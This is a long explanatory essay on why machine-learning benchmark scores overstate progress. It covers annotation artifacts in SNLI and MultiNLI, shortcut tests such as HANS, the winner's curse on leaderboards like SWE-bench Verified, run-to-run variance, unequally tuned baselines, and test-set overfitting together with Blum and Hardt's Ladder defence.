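Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions primed the writers. The sentences about dogs at the start of this section are the example that SNLI's workers received. The entailed sentence replaces "dogs" with "animals", drops the number and mentions the outdoors, and the neutral one adds a purpose. The PMI scores showed the same habits in the workers' sentences, but Gururangan and colleagues did not test the priming explanation by repeating the task with a different example. Priming also can't explain everything, because the example of a contradiction contains no negation and yet workers used negation heavily. A simpler explanation is that negation is a quick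 way to write a contradiction. Poliak and colleagues point out that nothing in the procedure encouraged workers to write less obvious sentences.

### How much of the leading scores came from clues?

To test whether leading models relied on clues in the hypothesis, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. They called a pair Easy if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and Hard otherwise. They then retrained DAM, ESIM and DIIN, three of the strongest NLI models of the time, on complete pairs and scored them on both parts.

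| Model | SNLI: all | SNLI: Easy | SNLI: Hard | MultiNLI matched: all | MultiNLI matched: Easy | MultiNLI matched: Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The results on mismatched MultiNLI were similar. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that most of the models' success comes from the Easy pairs, that the models rely heavily on artifacts, and that they are worse at inference than people had believed.

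The first part of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Easy pairs make up 67% of SNLI's test set, so DIIN's overall score is

0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 ≈ 62.6 + 24.0 = 86.6

which matches the reported 86.5% apart from rounding. Easy pairs account for 62.6 of those 86.6 points, or 72%. But a model that was equally good on both parts would still get 67% of its correct answers from Easy pairs, simply because there are more of them. The better evidence is the gap of about 21 points between the two parts.

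Even that gap has several possible causes. A pair can be Hard because its hypothesis contains no clue or a misleading one, or because the pair itself is difficult or badly labelled. People also disagreed about some labels, most often neutral ones. Human scores on the two parts would help separate these explanations, but Gururangan and colleagues don't report any.

Luck also affects the split, because a classifier that guesses among three labels is right a third of the time, so some Easy pairs contain no usable clue. If fastText had recognised the label in a share k of the pairs and guessed the rest, its accuracy would have been k + (1 − k)/3. Setting that equal to 0.67 gives a k of about 0.5. This crude model suggests that about half of SNLI could be solved from clues, rather than the two-thirds that fastText labelled correctly.

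DIIN's score of 72.7% on the Hard pairs is well above the 33% or so expected from random guessing. A model that used only fastText's clues would get 0%, because the Hard pairs are by definition the ones that fastText got wrong, so DIIN must have been using something else for most of them. The evidence supports the claim that clues inflated the scores, perhaps by as much as 14 points on SNLI if the Hard pairs are a fair test, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't do inference at all.

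### Did the models ignore the premise?

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa, a stronger language model than the three from 2018. It scored 91% on SNLI with both sentences and 70% with only the hypothesis. They then picked 300 SNLI pairs that a simple or hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly, which made them likely to contain artifacts, and rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the hypothesis has a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, and the rewritten one puts her on the ox in the Sahara. The hypothesis stays the same, so a model that relies on its clues will give the old label, which is now wrong.

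RoBERTa was right on about 73% of the rewritten pairs. Its accuracy ranged from 90%, when the label changed from contradiction to entailment, down to 42%, when it changed from neutral to entailment. A simple word-counting model that was also given both sentences got only 16%. So a model trained on data full of clues can still learn to use the premise, though not reliably. RoBERTa's result doesn't show that the weaker models of 2018 had learned to do so. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later covered more tasks and datasets, and found that models trained on complete questions may still rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

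A model can also use the premise without understanding it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts that involve both sentences. For example, a model might label a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise. This correctly labels the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but mislabels it when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". The shortcut usually works on MultiNLI, whose training set has 2,158 examples that support it and 261 that contradict it.

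McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from sentence templates. It has 30,000 pairs covering this shortcut and two narrower versions of it, and each shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of its pairs. They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, a language model then state of the art on that benchmark. All four almost always answered "entailment". On the pairs where that was wrong, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs where the second sentence just swapped the subject and object of the first.

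People don't make this mistake. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, averaging 76% on it, but their accuracy was about the same whether or not the correct answer was entailment. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, and BERT did very well on HANS. Its MultiNLI score barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The original BERT used the shortcut almost every time and the new version mostly avoided it, yet their MultiNLI scores were nearly the same. The fix was only partial, because when McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT handled a few of those types well but failed completely on others.

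### Why deleting the Easy pairs doesn't work

Gururangan and colleagues found that trying to fix the problem by keeping only the Hard pairs can create new artifacts. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain the word "no", and 80 of them are contradictions. A hypothesis-only classifier learns to answer "contradiction" for all 100 and gets those 80 right, so they count as Easy and are removed. None of the remaining 20 is a contradiction, so a model can use "no" to rule out that answer.

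Deleting Easy pairs also removes good questions. Replacing "dog" with "animal" is a valid inference that a model ought to learn. No individual pair is wrong, and the trouble lies in how often certain words go with certain labels. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the clues across the labels, or changing the instructions so that workers use a wider range of strategies. (Some later datasets use a model during construction to reject questions with obvious clues.)

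A hypothesis-only test also misses clues that depend on both sentences. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrate this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, chosen so that only the two words together reveal the label. A model given both sentences can then score 100% without understanding either, even though a model given only one can do no better than chance.

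Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in SNLI itself. A BERT classifier that received only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, so it solved about 15% of the pairs that had been Hard for it. In one of these pairs, the noun was "camera", the hypothesis was that a boy is crying, and the correct label was contradiction, apparently because children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it. Feng and colleagues regard the extra word as useless to a human reader. That seems too strong for another of their examples, in which the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. Some of the improvement may come from real information about the premise.

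### Which kind of Goodhart failure is this?

Gururangan and colleagues ask how far the models were "gaming" the task, but they don't mention Goodhart's law. "Gaming" suggests intention, but nobody had to intend this result. Workers wanted to finish their sentences quickly, and researchers wanted fewer errors. Training adjusts a model in whatever way reduces its errors on the training examples, and using a clue that predicts the label reduces them just as inferring the label does.

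"Ignored additional cause" fits this case best of the mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Researchers assumed that accuracy depended only on skill at inference, but it also depended on skill at picking up clues.

Extremal Goodhart fits less well, because it would mean that the score was a good guide among ordinary systems and became misleading only at the top. The clearest case of a misleading score was fastText's 67%, when the leaders were above 84%. The size of the dataset is a better argument for a change of regime. A program can hardly learn from a few hundred training examples that "sleeping" suggests a contradiction, but it can easily learn this from 550,000. However, the benchmark's designers chose the larger dataset, so the change did not come from selecting for high scores.

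A non-causal cobra effect is also plausible, though the table of Easy and Hard scores suggests that competition did not work mainly in this way. Researchers get publications for high scores, so they keep the designs that score best, and some of those may score best because they exploit clues. If this were the main effect, the leading models should have gained mostly on Easy pairs. But DIIN beat DAM on SNLI by 1.0 point on Easy pairs and by 3.3 points on Hard ones. Weighted by the size of each part, the Hard pairs account for about 60% of DIIN's overall lead on SNLI and about three-quarters of its lead on matched MultiNLI. The three models also rank in the same order on the Hard pairs as on the full tests.

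That comparison covers only three models, and there was less room to improve on Easy pairs, where scores were already above 90% on SNLI. Still, it suggests that the leaderboard ranked these systems correctly but exaggerated how good they were. SNLI's main problem seems to have been poor construct validity, since the clues were in the dataset before anyone competed on it. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a Goodhart effect requires optimisation to break the link between the goal and the proxy, and there is little evidence of that here.

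Other researchers use the categories differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies "causal Goodhart" to a model that learns to judge answers by their length because informative answers tend to be long. Choosing answers with that model then produces longer ones that are no better. SNLI's length clue would be causal under that usage, but under Manheim and Garrabrant's only if training a model counts as intervening on its answers.

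### Leaving out part of the question today

The scores date from 2018, and today's language models are far more capable than DIIN or BERT. But researchers still test benchmarks by withholding part of each question, and models still often do surprisingly well.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks without the questions. All 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions where guessing would score about 25%.

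fastText had learned its clues from SNLI's training data, and that can't be the whole explanation here. Balepur and colleagues examined 180 of the written explanations that models produce before answering. Some relied on shallow clues. One model saw the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle, and picked the engine because it doesn't belong in a kitchen. That was the correct answer to a question about reactions that give off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the trick stopped working.

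More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that made no sense, or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the ARC question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question isn't always a flaw, since a student with partial knowledge does the same thing. But the models may have seen these public questions in training, and their written explanations may not describe how they reached their answers.

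Even when a model uses the options sensibly, its score can overstate how well it would do without them. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports the opposite test, in which models answered 2,576 medical questions without seeing the options. The accuracy of 12 models fell by an average of 31.3 percentage points. Some of that drop is expected, because recalling an answer is harder than recognising it. The options also made the differences between models look smaller. The larger model from each company led the smaller one by 10.1 points with the options and by 13.4 points without them.

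Questions about images are the closest modern parallel to SNLI. When *HumanVQA* (2026) removed the images from a benchmark of these questions, accuracy fell from between 57% and 94% to between 49% and 60%. GPT-6-Luna, a recent model, fell from 88.4% to 54.3%. *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7% accuracy without images on AI2D, a benchmark of science diagrams. It explains that the wording of some questions leaves only one plausible answer, and that other questions are really about general knowledge.

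*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six image and video benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, and they often described the missing image in detail as if they had it. That percentage overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a set of medical questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and about 44% without them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. Guessing alone would score 20%. Subtracting those 20 points from both scores lowers the share it kept to 52%, which is still a lot for a test of reading medical images.

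Asadi and colleagues also repeated the 2018 experiment almost exactly. They trained a small text-only language model on the text of about 573,000 questions about chest X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. The base model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions. It must have learned patterns in how the questions were written.

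Their remedy resembles keeping only the Hard pairs and has similar weaknesses. They deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed 74–77% of the questions in three benchmarks. But even if the questions contained no clues, three models guessing independently among five options would get 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of them deleted. On the questions that survived in a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the image fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. This suggests that the surviving questions are unusually difficult or misleading, as some of the Hard pairs may have been. The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the same model came first on all three before and after the deletion.

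A low score without the image doesn't always mean that a benchmark is sound. A video benchmark's creators had reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 15% from the text alone, which is worse than guessing among four options. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) got 41.4% from the same model and attributes the difference to the instructions. Models that had refused to answer without the video answered when the wording was slightly different. Similarly, Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without mentioning it.

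Results also vary between tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that removing the images lowered models' scores by up to 60 percentage points on some tasks and made almost no difference on others. On one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, a model scored 100% without images. By contrast, *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a benchmark on which openly available models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it.

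## How much of a new record is real improvement?

A record can overstate progress even when the test questions have no flaws like the clues in SNLI. The winning team may have been lucky, which makes its score too high. Or it may have tuned its new method carefully and the old one hardly at all. In that case the score can be accurate, but the comparison can still make the wrong method look better.

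### The best of ten equal systems

Suppose a system can solve 79% of all programming tasks of some kind, and a benchmark contains 500 of them. The system's score will rarely be exactly 79%, because some sets of 500 tasks happen to suit it better than others. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance deviation, is

√(0.79 × 0.21 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points. For a single system, the deviation is about as likely to be up as down. Now suppose ten systems all have a true success rate of 79% and their deviations are independent. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the expected top score is about 81.8%. This is 2.8 points too high, and the other nine systems are just as good as the winner. With 100 such systems, the top score would be about 4.6 points too high.

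This is the winner's curse, a case of regressional Goodhart. The overstatement is usually smaller in practice because real systems tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. An easy set of 500 tasks raises all their scores without giving any system an advantage. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, from 2.8 points to 1.4.

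The overstatement is also larger when the competitors are close. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two systems with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The worse system won 43% of the time. The winning score averaged 51.5%, but the winner's true success rate averaged only 50.3%. With a ten-point gap between the true rates, the average overstatement fell below 0.01 points because the better system almost always won.

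### Correcting a real leaderboard

On a real leaderboard nobody knows the true success rates, so Xu and colleagues estimate the overstatement with a bootstrap, a statistical method that imitates drawing new samples by redrawing from the existing one. They applied it to the February 2026 leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real software projects. The leaderboard ranked 173 systems, each a language model combined with software that lets it read and edit code. The data form a table with a row for each task and a column for each system, and each cell records whether the system solved the task. The procedure has five steps.

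1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, putting each one back before the next draw. Keep whole rows, so that every system faces the same tasks.
2. Rank the systems by their scores on these 268 tasks.
3. Take the winner's score on the 268 tasks and subtract the same system's score on all 500.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because a smaller sample contains more luck than the full benchmark.

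The full benchmark plays the part of the unknown population here, and each redrawn set plays the part of the benchmark. Since the winner's score on the full benchmark is known, the third step measures how lucky it was on the redrawn set. The same calculation works for any other rank k. With m tasks in each of B redrawn sets and N tasks in the benchmark, the adjustment is

b(k) = √(m/N) × (1/B) Σ (score in the redrawn set − score on the full benchmark)

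where both scores belong to the system that came kth in that redrawn set.

A standard bootstrap would redraw all 500 tasks. This works badly when systems are nearly tied, because the small gaps between their published scores are partly luck, but the bootstrap reproduces them as if they were real. Redrawing fewer tasks adds noise, which makes those gaps matter less. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The standard bootstrap left 0.46 points of that error uncorrected, and the smaller redraws left 0.21.

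Two systems shared first place on the real leaderboard with 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. Each came first in about 30% of the redrawn sets, compared with 26% for the third-placed system, which scored 78.8%. Xu and colleagues also calculated a range of ranks for each system that covers at least 80% of the redrawn sets. They put systems in the same tier if their ranges overlap, and the top tier contains 13 systems.

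They ran the same analysis on 13 other benchmarks. The adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of the 14. On 12 of them, more than one system shared the top tier. The table gives five examples.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Adjusted | Systems in top tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
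| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| WildBench, real users' requests | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The two largest adjustments are on the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The telecom benchmark is also fairly small, but its leader is far enough ahead that luck hardly matters.

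To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, picked a winner on one half and scored it on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was 2.38 points too high before the correction and off by 0.73 points after it. On SWE-bench Verified, the uncorrected score was 1.96 points too high. Halving the number of tasks makes the overstatement about √2 times as large, so this suggests an overstatement of roughly 1.4 points on the full benchmark, compared with the 0.9 that the correction removes. Part of the difference comes from the tie, because 0.9 is the average of the adjustments for first and second place, and the adjustment for first place alone is 1.12. Redrawing fewer than 268 tasks also gives larger estimates, up to 1.91. The true overstatement is therefore probably somewhat more than 0.9 points, though the method can also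 overcorrect. In the simulation with a ten-point gap, it subtracted about 0.18 points from a winner that needed almost no correction.

The size of the top tier is much less certain than the size of the adjustment. The basic method treats the 500 tasks as independent draws from one population, but they come from only 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues allowed results on tasks from the same project to be correlated, the adjustment for first place only rose from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 systems to four. The top tier grew to 29 systems when they used the original method with ranges that cover 99% of the redrawn sets.

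### Were the records of 2025 just luck?

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues estimate that the leaders' scores were inflated by 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 rises were smaller than that. They conclude that a team should lead by more than 0.9 points before confidently claiming the state of the art.

Those seven of the 13 improvements may still be real. The 0.9-point figure describes the leaders of February 2026, not the systems that held the record during 2025. The old records were also inflated, and when two scores are inflated by the same amount, the difference between them is correct. Many small steps can also add up to an improvement too large for luck to explain.

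A single small gain provides little evidence of real improvement. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a rise of 0.8 points means four more solved tasks. Suppose the new and old systems get different results on 60 tasks, with the new one solving 32 of these and the old one solving the other 28. If the two were equally good, each of those 60 tasks would be like a coin toss, and the new system would solve at least 32 of them about 35% of the time.

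Adding more tasks would reduce the expected overstatement, but slowly. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving it takes about four times as many tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, reducing it to half a point would take roughly 2,500 tasks, and reducing it to a tenth of a point would take about 63,000.

### Running the same system again

Xu and colleagues take each system's published results as given. But a language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because it usually chooses each word partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much this changes scores on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They tested three models, each with two sets of supporting software and two levels of randomness, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the full benchmark. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

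One combination, built on the model Qwen3-32B, averaged 23.9%, with single runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4% and a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, so a developer who reran the system unchanged would see an apparent improvement of two points or more about one time in six. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most papers report a single run.

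Scores still varied between runs when the randomness was set to zero, with Qwen3-32B's ranging from 19.8% to 25.2%. In theory, the model then always picks the most probable next word, but rounding errors and the way the hardware groups its calculations still produce small differences. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of the text and then took different approaches to the task.

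When a system is run only once, the usual formula for the standard error covers both this randomness between runs and the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. For the Qwen3-32B system, it gives √(0.239 × 0.761 / 500), or 1.9 points. The standard deviation between runs was 1.4 points, so differences between runs account for about half of the variance ((1.4/1.9)² ≈ 0.54). For a stronger system, which averaged 63.5%, the share was about a quarter. Averaging many runs removes this share of the variance, but only adding tasks can reduce the rest.

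Scores swing much more on small benchmarks. AIME'24, a popular test of mathematical reasoning, consists of 30 problems from an American school competition, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices. They report that scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and up to 13 on AMC'23, a similar test with 40 problems. They call this spread a standard deviation, but if the answers vary independently, the standard deviation of a score on 30 problems is at most 9.1 points. The 15 points are more likely the difference between high and low runs.

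Hochlehnert and colleagues then looked at small models that other teams had trained further to improve their mathematics. The gains on AIME'24 all fell within the range of scores from single runs of the original model. This doesn't show that the gains were noise, because several of those teams had averaged 16 or more runs, and an average varies much less than a single run. The re-test under uniform conditions is more convincing. Training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) produced little or no statistically significant improvement over the original model, while the gains from training on worked solutions held up much better. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

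### When only the new method gets tuned

Repeated runs and larger test sets don't correct an unequal comparison. Before training a program, its builders choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the program. Trying different values for these settings, called tuning, can make a large difference to the results.

Suppose a fourth team enters the contest to recognise complaints with a new method. It tries 50 combinations of settings, and the best gets 88 of the 100 letters right. It trains the old method only once, with default settings, and gets 85. The team reports that its method is three points better, but the old method might also have reached 88 with 50 attempts. In that case, the record would still be genuine, apart from luck, and the company could use the program. Other researchers would be wrong to switch to the new method, though,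 because the improvement came from tuning. Unequal tuning therefore does much more harm to comparisons of methods than to comparisons of finished products.

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori et al., 2021) reviewed 107 papers that examined how researchers evaluate programs in different areas of machine learning. Weak baselines, or poor versions of the older methods used for comparison, came up repeatedly. For example, when researchers re-tested recommender systems, which predict what a customer will like, a simple older technique outperformed all the newer methods once it was well tuned. In document search, a method from 2004 beat every neural network developed for the purpose by 2019.

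Tuning is only one of the things that can differ. In metric learning, programs learn to judge how similar two images are. Several teams re-tested the leading methods with the same underlying network and the same computing budget for tuning, and the differences between the best methods were marginal at best. Most of the apparent progress had come from newer papers using better networks and more tuning. Researchers also credited a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO with an advantage over its predecessor, TRPO, but PPO's code contained several small improvements unrelated to its main idea. These improvements made more difference than the change of algorithm, and TRPO with them beat PPO without them. PPO was still better when both or neither had the improvements.

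Even the scoring can differ between papers. BLEU, a word-overlap score for translations, depends on details such as whether the text is lowercased, and Liao and colleagues report that such choices can shift it by as much as 1.8 points. On one translation leaderboard, first and second place were 0.14 points apart.

The review shows that the problem occurs in many areas, but not how common it is. People are more likely to retest results they doubt, so a collection of critical papers will contain more failures than a random sample of records.

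In 2020, the main conference on recommender systems introduced a special track for such checks, which Said and Bellogín (2026) describe in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*. The track published two papers in its first year and 22 in 2025, partly because the organisers began to accept other kinds of work, such as new datasets and software. Said and Bellogín find that the track has made the research more transparent. But the re-tests mostly use the same few datasets and scoring rules as the work they examine, so a method could pass a fair re-test and still fail on other data.

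### Re-testing ways to adapt a language model

A recent case concerns LoRA, a cheap way to adapt a large language model to a particular job. Normal training changes all of the model's numbers, of which there are often billions. LoRA leaves them as they are and trains a small correction. If a layer of the model multiplies its input x by a large matrix W, LoRA computes

h = Wx + γBAx

where A and B are two thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A and B, with 16 rows and 16 columns respectively, contain about 131,000 together, or less than 1% as many.

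Many researchers have proposed improved versions of LoRA, often reporting large gains. One paper, *PiSSA*, reported about 10% better accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined how 64 papers on such variants made their comparisons. Of these, 46 used one fixed learning rate. Only one tuned all three of the learning rate, the size of LoRA's thin matrices and the number of examples per training step.

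Lee and colleagues then compared nine variants with the original, tuning all ten methods equally. They tested them on mathematics, common sense, programming and following instructions, using four models with between 0.6 and 13 billion parameters. At their best settings, all ten methods scored within one or two per cent of each other. On mathematics with the smallest model, the best and worst methods were 0.84 points apart when averaged over three training runs each. Some variants did slightly better than the original with larger matrices and slightly worse with smaller ones, while others did the reverse.

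The methods differed in which learning rate suited them. PiSSA worked best with one about ten times lower than the original LoRA did. According to a standard result in learning theory, the best learning rate η* follows

η* ∝ 1/λ

where λ measures how sharply the training error curves around the current position, in the direction where it curves most. On a sharper curve, a large step is more likely to overshoot the lowest point. PiSSA starts training at a point where the curve is much sharper, so it needs smaller steps. A researcher who fixes a low learning rate for everyone will find that PiSSA wins, and one who fixes a high rate may find the opposite.

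*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how large an apparent gain a poorly chosen learning rate can produce. At the lowest of eight learning rates, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on school mathematics problems, while the original LoRA scored 52.8%. The original's first training steps are very small, so it barely learns at such a low rate. A better learning rate compensates for this and removes LoRA-GA's advantage. On a programming test, only two variants beat the original, and only slightly.

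A method that works well even with badly chosen settings would still be useful, since many people lack the resources to tune, but the papers didn't claim this property. To demonstrate it, researchers would have to compare how wide a range of settings each method works well with.

Lee and colleagues also cite an older example, in which Melis and colleagues re-tested two published improvements to the LSTM, a kind of neural network then common in language modelling. The inventors of these changes had credited the gains to more complex designs, but the gains came from better tuning. With equally careful tuning for every design, the standard LSTM performed best.

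### What equal tuning leaves standing

Some improvements survive a fair comparison. An optimizer is the procedure for changing a model's parameters at each training step. AdamW has long been the standard choice for language models, and the inventors of newer optimizers have often claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten others on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned every optimizer on the smaller models, changing one setting at a time until no change helped, and used the results to predict good settings for the largest.

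Several earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in this recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. A new optimizer could therefore appear twice as fast as AdamW only because AdamW was poorly tuned. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup shrank as the models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

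An optimizer that is 1.1 times as fast needs about 9% less training text to reach the same result, a useful saving when training is expensive. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, used a version of Muon, one of the faster optimizers in the study. The progress was real but much smaller than the papers had claimed, and it is unclear how much of the speedup remains for models hundreds of times larger.

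Researchers can produce unequal comparisons without cheating. The inventors of the optimizer Lion found that it beat AdamW. The inventors of Sophia, another optimizer, found that AdamW was slightly better than Lion and that Sophia was better than both. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) speculates that inventors tune their own method more successfully because they know it best.

Giving every method the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair. AdamW worked best with the weight decay setting at about 0.1 and Lion with it at about 0.6, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that AdamW's settings can also be unfair to a new optimizer, and recommends a similar tuning budget for each. It lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline. Testing every combination of three values for just one setting from each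 group would take 3⁹, or 19,683, runs. Changing one setting at a time takes far fewer, but it can miss values that only work well together.

Even careful re-tests can disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also compared tuned optimizers and found that some did worse than AdamW and others did better for certain lengths of training. It ranked an optimizer called Mars above Muon, but Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is the amount of text each study processed per training step. The other study's most thorough tuning used at most 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) per step, while they used at least 400,000, which made better use of their larger set of chips. Mars works by averaging out noise, and there is more noise when each step uses less text. Each ranking may be right for the hardware it was produced on.

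## Does a test set wear out when everyone tunes against it?

Luck and unequal tuning can distort a comparison even if each team looks at the test set only once. Most teams look far more often and use what they see to decide what to try next. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), researchers should ideally keep a test set in a "vault" until the end of a project, but in practice they publish test sets on the internet. Moritz Hardt notes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Each of those papers required many more test runs than it reports.

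ImageNet's organisers kept the labels of the official test images secret, so researchers usually both tune their programs and report their scores on a separate set of 50,000 "validation" images. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, point out that the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used toolkit, scores a program on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the version that did best.

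Each score on a test set provides a little information about its items. Adaptive overfitting occurs when people repeatedly use these scores to choose the next system, and scores on that test set become increasingly inflated as a result.

### Why many tests are safe without feedback

Suppose k programs take a test with N items, and their builders finish all of them before seeing any score. The chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most

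2k × exp(−2ε²N)

On a test set of 10,000 items, a single program's score is within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, the scores of 1,000 programs are all within 2.3 points, and those of a million programs are all within 3.0. This margin is proportional to √(log k / N) for k programs and N items, so it grows slowly enough with k for one large test set to serve a whole research field.

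The formula's guarantee requires that the programs don't depend on the test items. Once a builder uses one program's score to design the next program, the new program depends on those items, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### Scoring 60% without reading the questions

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much damage feedback from a test set can do, with an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. The version below is slightly stronger and uses a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions.

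1. Submit 1,000 answer sheets filled in at random. Their scores will cluster around 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, or 50 questions.
2. Flip every answer on each sheet that scores under 50%. A sheet with 4,960 right answers becomes one with 5,040, which is about the average after flipping.
3. Answer each question by a majority vote of the 1,000 sheets.

After the second step, each sheet has a 50.4% chance of being right on any given question. The right answer therefore leads by eight votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 32, so it wins the vote on about 60% of the questions. On new questions, the same method would score 50%.

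Blum and Hardt discard the bad sheets instead of flipping them, and discarding would give about 57% here. The best of the 1,000 random sheets would score only about 51.6% on its own.

The inflation is proportional to √(k/N), where k is the number of submissions and N the number of test items. Four times as many submissions roughly double it, so 4,000 sheets would reach about 69%. Rounding the published scores does little to prevent this unless it is coarser than about 1/√N, which is one percentage point in this example.

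### How the Ladder limits the leak

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, shows a team its new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise, the team sees its previous best again. The Ladder also rounds each new score it shows to a multiple of the margin.

With a margin of one percentage point, a team's published score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions it makes, so the team learns very little about the test items. The attack above fails because it needs the scores of all 1,000 sheets, and in a random series of that length only about seven sheets beat everything before them. The attacker learns nothing useful about the rest. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to (log k / N)^(1/3), and that no method can do better than √(log k / N).

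They also re-ran a real competition with 1,785 submissions, using a version that sets its margin automatically. The rankings were almost the same as the official ones, and the few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant. The protection therefore barely changed the rankings, though there was also little overfitting to prevent.

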